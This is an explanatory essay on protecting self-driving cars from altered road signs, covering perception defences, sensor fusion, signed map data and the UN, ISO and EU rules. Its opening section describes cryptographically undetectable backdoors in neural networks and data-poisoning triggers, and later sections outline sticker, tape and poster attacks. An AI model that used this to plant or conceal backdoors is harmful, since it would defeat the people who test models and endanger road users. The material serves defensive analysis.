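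A tester who can read the whole model may notice the added check. Goldwasser and others therefore gave a second construction, in which the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and even someone with all the parameters and the training data can't detect the tampering. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Later researchers extended it to arbitrary networks, but they relied on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a statistically undetectable construction for deep networks, meaning that tampered and honest weights have almost the same probability distribution, so extra computing power doesn't help the tester.

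It may still be possible to remove or block an undetectable backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser and others, studies how to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Randomized smoothing also helps, because its certificate holds for any underlying classifier. If the buyer adds the noise, no backdoor can change the smoothed label within the certified radius.

The trigger also limits what an attacker can do on the road. A signature hidden in fine details probably wouldn't survive printing and photography, so the attacker might have to feed the image directly into the car's computer. The Post-it note used as a trigger in *BadNets* does survive being photographed, but *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through the training data lack cryptographic protection.

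### Impossible or only unsolved

No classifier that receives only pixels can distinguish an official sign from a perfect forgery, or correctly give the same label before and after a change that turns one valid sign into another. If secure digital signatures exist, a carmaker can't rule out a backdoor in a supplier's model just by submitting test pictures. More data and faster computers wouldn't remove these limits, so protection has to come from other sources, such as a map that records the official signs or control over who trains the model.

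No theorem rules out a classifier that reads a stop sign correctly despite a few stickers. People read the stickered signs in the RP2 tests without difficulty, so the pictures still contained enough information, although nobody had designed those stickers to fool people. Nobody yet knows whether a computer can learn to use that information reliably from a practical amount of data. The theorems that suggest it can't are about spheres, bell curves and problems built to be hard. A proof about road signs would need a mathematical description of how real signs look to a camera.

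## Protecting the car when perception is fooled

No known method guarantees that a classifier will classify every altered sign correctly, so a manufacturer has to plan for wrong labels. The car's other systems can check the camera's reading against other information and keep the speed low enough for a late correction to help. If the readings conflict, they can also stop the car or refer the decision to a person.

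### One stop sign, two cars

Suppose that someone puts stickers on the stop sign at a junction, and that a car's software reads the sign as "Speed Limit 45" until the car is 8 metres away. The first car has one camera and no map, and it approaches at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. Its tracker links the readings into one speed limit sign, so its planner has no reason to brake. At 8 metres the stickers stop working and the software finally reports a stop sign. Braking from 30 mph takes about 15 metres, which is a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. Even if the car brakes at once, its speed at the stop line is

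$$v=\sqrt{13.4^2-2\times 6\times 8}\approx 9.1\text{ m/s}$$

or about 20 mph, and it rolls on into the junction.

The second car has the same camera and classifier, so it gets the same wrong label. But its stored map includes a stop sign at this junction, and its planner brakes for that sign regardless of what the camera detects, so the car stops at the line. Its other protections matter when the map is wrong, out of date or missing.

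### Signs on a map

To use a map of signs, a car has to know where it is, which it can work out by matching kerbs, poles and buildings to the map. Putting stickers on one sign or knocking it over hardly affects that match.

The map can't contain a sign that went up after the last survey. Roadworks are the usual case, and Gupta and Passerone count unplanned construction zones among the sudden events that a vehicle's vision system has to handle. A worker holding up a stop sign won't be on the map either. An attack can also corrupt the map. If the survey vehicle uses a similar classifier and passes the junction while the stickers are up, it may record a speed limit sign, and every car in the fleet then receives the error. People checking the survey pictures would probably catch it.

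It is harder to decide what the car should do when the camera detects a stop sign that isn't on the map. Suppose that road crews have put up a new or temporary stop sign at 1 in 10,000 junctions where the map shows none, and that the software reports a false one at 1 in 100,000. Then 10 out of every 11 unmapped stop signs it reports are real, and the car should obey them. But an attacker can exploit this rule with a poster that the detector classifies as a stop sign. A manufacturer could program the car to ignore unmapped signs, but then it would drive through roadworks without stopping at real temporary signs.

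Taking the more cautious of two readings is a reasonable default. If the map gives a limit of 30 mph and the camera reads 80, the car keeps to 30, and McAfee's strip of tape has no effect. But if a poster makes the camera read 5, the same default slows the car to 5 mph on a 30 mph road with traffic coming up behind it.

### Two sensors and one attacker

Lidar can check some camera readings because it measures shape. A stop sign is an octagon and a US speed limit sign is a rectangle, and stickers don't change the outline. Lidar can also expose some false objects. Gupta and Passerone describe AdvRoad, a poster that looks like part of the road surface but makes camera-based detectors report an obstacle. A lidar that measures flat road at the same spot contradicts the camera. Lidar is much less useful for telling a 30 sign from an 80 sign, because they have the same shape.

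Manufacturers like to have two sensors because of a simple multiplication. If $A$ is a failure of the first sensor and $B$ a failure of the second, the chance that both fail is

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$$

where $P(B\mid A)$ is the chance that the second fails when the first already has. If each sensor fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, $P(B\mid A)$ is still 1 in 10,000, and both fail once in 100 million cases.

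That figure is very sensitive to the assumption. Fog, for example, degrades both camera and lidar. If each sensor fails with probability $p$ and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$, the chance of a joint failure is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

A correlation of only 0.01 between failures, which would be hard to notice in test data, raises the probability of joint failure to about one in a million, roughly 100 times what it would be if the failures were independent.

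An attacker who builds one object to fool both sensors removes the independence between their failures. When the object fools the camera, it also fools the lidar, so $P(B\mid A)$ is close to 1. Suppose that one sign in a million carries such an object and that it fools both sensors half the time. Attacks then cause 50 joint failures for every one that happens by chance, and nobody could have predicted them from ordinary driving data, however much they collected.

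A 3D-printed object has fooled camera and lidar together, and Gupta and Passerone describe a patch that hides a pedestrian from both a visible-light detector and an infrared one. Combining the readings at a different point in the software may not help, judging by tests of the frustum attack on systems that fuse raw features, finished detections and tracks.

A second sensor makes the attacker's work harder. In the rooftop tests of production cars, about 1 in 15 combinations of attack and car worked. If an attacker had to fool two unfamiliar detectors, each with those same odds and independent of the other, a design would work on both about 1 time in 225. This protection lasts only until the attacker gets a car to practise on.

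The rule for combining sources also determines which error the car makes. The table assumes that each source misses 1 in 10,000 real stop signs, reports a false one at 1 in 10,000 places without a sign, and makes errors independently of the others.

| Rule for stopping | Real sign missed | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sources reports a sign | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Both of two sources report a sign | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
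| At least two of three sources report a sign | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 33 million |

Under the first rule, an attacker has to fool both sources to hide a sign but only one to create a false one. The second rule reverses this. With three sources, the attacker has to fool two to do either. This is the best argument for adding a map to camera and lidar, since an object at the roadside can't change a map the car has already stored.

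Successive frames from one camera are a much weaker check because the same stickers appear in all of them. They can still reveal an attack that works only from some distances, since a real sign doesn't change from a speed limit to a stop sign as the car gets closer. A car that stores a sign after one detection will also keep a false reading.

### Slowing down and watching the side road

A car can avoid a collision at a junction without reading any sign, by checking whether another vehicle is about to cross its path. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 mph and is 15 metres from a junction 12 metres wide. This is the last point where it can still stop before the junction. To clear the junction, a car 5 metres long has to travel 15 + 12 + 5 = 32 metres, which takes 2.4 seconds. In that time, a vehicle on the side road covers 32 metres at 30 mph, or 48 metres at 45 mph. The car can safely continue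 only if it can see at least that far in both directions and the road is empty.

At many junctions a hedge or a building blocks the view, which is often why there is a stop sign. The car has to slow down there until it can see enough. Slowing down also helps it stop in time if it detects the sign late. From 15 mph the car needs only 3.7 metres to stop, so if it detects the stickered sign at 8 metres, it has about 0.6 seconds to react.

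These checks still leave gaps. A cyclist is harder to detect than a truck, and a driver with priority may speed up because they expect the other car to stop. The car also breaks the law if it fails to stop where required at an empty junction, even though nobody gets hurt. It can't slow to 15 mph at every junction on a main road without surprising the drivers behind, so a planner would have to slow the car only at junctions where it has no reliable record of who has priority.

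### Limited areas, safe stops and remote help

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive. A small domain is easier to protect. If an operator runs hundreds of cars in one city, they pass most signs every day, and the operator can notice when a sign changes. A speed cap limits the damage from a false reading. A car restricted to 35 mph won't accelerate towards 85, even if tape on a sign makes it misread the limit. The energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 25 mph has 31% of the energy it would have at 45. Someone can still alter a sign inside the domain.

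When its readings conflict, the car can pull over or come to a controlled stop, but only if it detects the conflict. The first car at the stickered sign had a single confident label and nothing to compare it with, so a safe-stop function would never have started. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a car that halts in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. People in San Francisco have already trapped robotaxis by relying on their caution around cones and pedestrians, and every added trigger for stopping gives them another way to do it.

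A remote helper who sees the camera picture will usually recognise a stickered stop sign at once, but the answer will reach a moving car too late. If it takes five seconds to arrive, a car at 30 mph will have travelled 67 metres. The car therefore has to slow down or stop before it asks. The number of helpers is also limited. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald from June 2026. If each car asked for help once an hour and each request took 30 seconds, about 67 helpers would be busy at any moment, rising to about 670 if each car asked ten times an hour.

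Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage or a disguise can also fool a human who classifies pictures directly, and that people short of time sometimes misread even slightly altered images. Attackers can also target the connection to the car. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed adding risks from remote operators, including false messages and unauthorised access, to the UN's list of vehicle cyber threats, according to *UN R155* (2026), an entry on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs.

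### Signed road data

A metal sign carries no proof of who put it there. A road authority could publish the same information as a digital record that gives the type of sign, its exact position, the direction it faces and the dates when it applies. The authority would sign the record with a secret key, and any car could check the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker without the secret key changed "stop" to "speed limit 45" in the record, or made up a record for a stop sign that doesn't exist, the check would fail.

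*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the vehicle cybersecurity rules of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), already requires this kind of check for digital messages. A vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. The regulation also lists threats that a signature does not prevent. An attacker may replay an old message, flood or block the channel, send false satellite positions or steal the keys.

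If a city removes a stop sign, the old record still has a valid signature and an attacker could replay it, so each record needs an expiry date. With daily expiry, a replayed record is useful for at most a day, but a car that has been out of contact for longer has no valid data. Blocking is harder to handle, because if each sign has its own record, an attacker can hide a sign by suppressing its record. The authority can prevent this by signing the complete list of signs for each stretch of road, so that a car can distinguish a missing record from the absence of a stop sign.

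A signed code printed on the sign would not need a network. The code would have to include the sign's location, or an attacker could copy a genuine code and put it up somewhere else. Anyone could still cover the code with a sticker.

A signature proves only that the authority issued the record. The record can still be wrong because a clerk entered the wrong junction, or out of date because a road crew forgot to register a temporary limit. The car also has to know its own position accurately to apply the record to the right road. Signed records protect against altered signs, but pedestrians, fallen trees and other cars don't have them, so the rest of perception is as exposed as before.

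### UN rules on cybersecurity

Regulation 155 applies to nearly every road vehicle with an electronic control unit in the countries that have adopted it. The manufacturer needs a certified cyber security management system, which is a set of procedures for identifying risks, testing vehicles, watching for attacks and responding to them, from development until the last car of the type is off the road. The certificate is valid for up to three years. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer must also carry out an exhaustive risk assessment and protect the vehicle against the risks it finds. The manufacturer must report to the authority at least once a year.

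An altered stop sign fits badly into these rules. UNECE defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and stickers on a sign don't touch any component of the car. The annex of threats covers servers, messages, updates, ports and malware, but doesn't mention adversarial examples or altered signs. Its closest entry is the manipulation of information that a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The listed remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which makes no sense for a sign on a public road. Elsewhere, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data.

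A manufacturer still can't simply ignore altered signs, because its assessment must cover "any other relevant risk" and it must replace an unsuitable listed remedy with a suitable one. But the manufacturer is the first to judge which risks are relevant.

The manufacturer has to test whether its measures are effective. The authority then checks documents and tests a sample vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. Authorities have to tell one another what minimum performance levels they use, so some may well set demanding ones, but the regulation itself sets none for perception. A car could pass with a well-documented process and no published figure for how often a stickered sign fools it.

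### The regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for cars that drive themselves entirely, with separate versions for two international agreements. The version that will allow a car approved in one country to be sold in others was not yet in force in autumn 2026. The formal notice to governments (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July and gives them six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of the 62 parties object. That would take at least 13 objections, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. An official told AFP that he expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

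The United States, Canada and China belong only to the other agreement, under which the rules take effect in a country once it puts them into its own law. The US road safety regulator's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) explains that a country may incorporate all or part of them, or notify the forum that it can't. The vote alone therefore doesn't bind carmakers in the United States. Neither version covers driver assistance, so the rules wouldn't have applied to the cars in the rooftop tests or to Tesla's Autopilot.

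The main document a manufacturer has to produce is a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. For stop signs, the manufacturer might claim that the car almost never enters a junction when it should have stopped. It would divide this into smaller claims about the map, the detector and the brakes, and support each with tests. An assessor can then look for a weak step in the argument. If the manufacturer multiplies two failure rates of 1 in 10,000, the assessor should ask what makes the failures independent, and whether they would still be independent if an attacker tried to cause both.

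The rules depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's management system and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes sense because a fixed test would soon be out of date, and a manufacturer could train its car to pass it. But a safety case covers only the hazards its author thought to include. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the guidance meant to explain what evidence authorities should accept was still due for revision before a meeting in September 2026.

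One useful standard in the draft was that an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A careful human stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drives through falls short in that situation. A manufacturer could reply that the comparison should cover all driving, where its car may be safer overall. The cars must also record safety-relevant data, which could help investigators recognise an attack after a crash.

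### Three ISO standards

Engineers turn to industry standards for more detailed methods. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering, including how to analyse threats and rate their risk. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing in the car is broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including how to choose training data and build the safety argument for a learned component.

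An altered sign can easily be overlooked under the first two standards. The alteration is deliberate, so a safety team may leave it to the security team, which may be busy with networks and software updates. Regulation 155 doesn't make any of the three compulsory. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434 and an earlier version of ISO 21448 only in a footnote, as examples of what an approval authority's staff should know. Following all three shows that a company has looked for hazards systematically, but none of them sets a minimum accuracy for recognizing signs with stickers on them.

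### The EU AI Act and type-approved cars

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against attacks such as adversarial examples, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Act's text, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to such inputs "where appropriate". Providers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but this could be accuracy on clean inputs.

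Most of this doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act divides products that already have their own safety laws into two groups, and vehicles that need type approval are in the second, Section B of Annex I. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk systems in that group, which excludes Article 15.

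The AI Act can still affect cars indirectly. The European Commission's *Article 109* adds a paragraph to the EU's vehicle safety regulation. The Commission must now take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, including Article 15, when it writes detailed rules for automated vehicles whose safety components use AI. It could therefore require tests with adversarial examples in future vehicle rules, but "taken into account" leaves it a lot of freedom.

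### Measuring resistance

None of these documents gives a measured level of resistance to attack. Such a measurement might show that, when the attacker has a copy of the model, a car fails to stop on fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches at 30 mph to a stop sign with stickers on up to 5% of its face. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 approaches without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%), whereas the rooftop tests had three drives for each combination.

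Even 3,000 drives would support the claim only for the patterns tested. The tester would also need to run adaptive attacks on the whole car, including its map and its rules for combining sensors, and repeat the work after each major software update. Gupta and Passerone propose that future research develop shared datasets, metrics and test procedures for vehicle vision systems. Until such a test exists, a regulator can ask a manufacturer how it manages the risk of altered signs, but has no standard figure for comparing cars' resistance.
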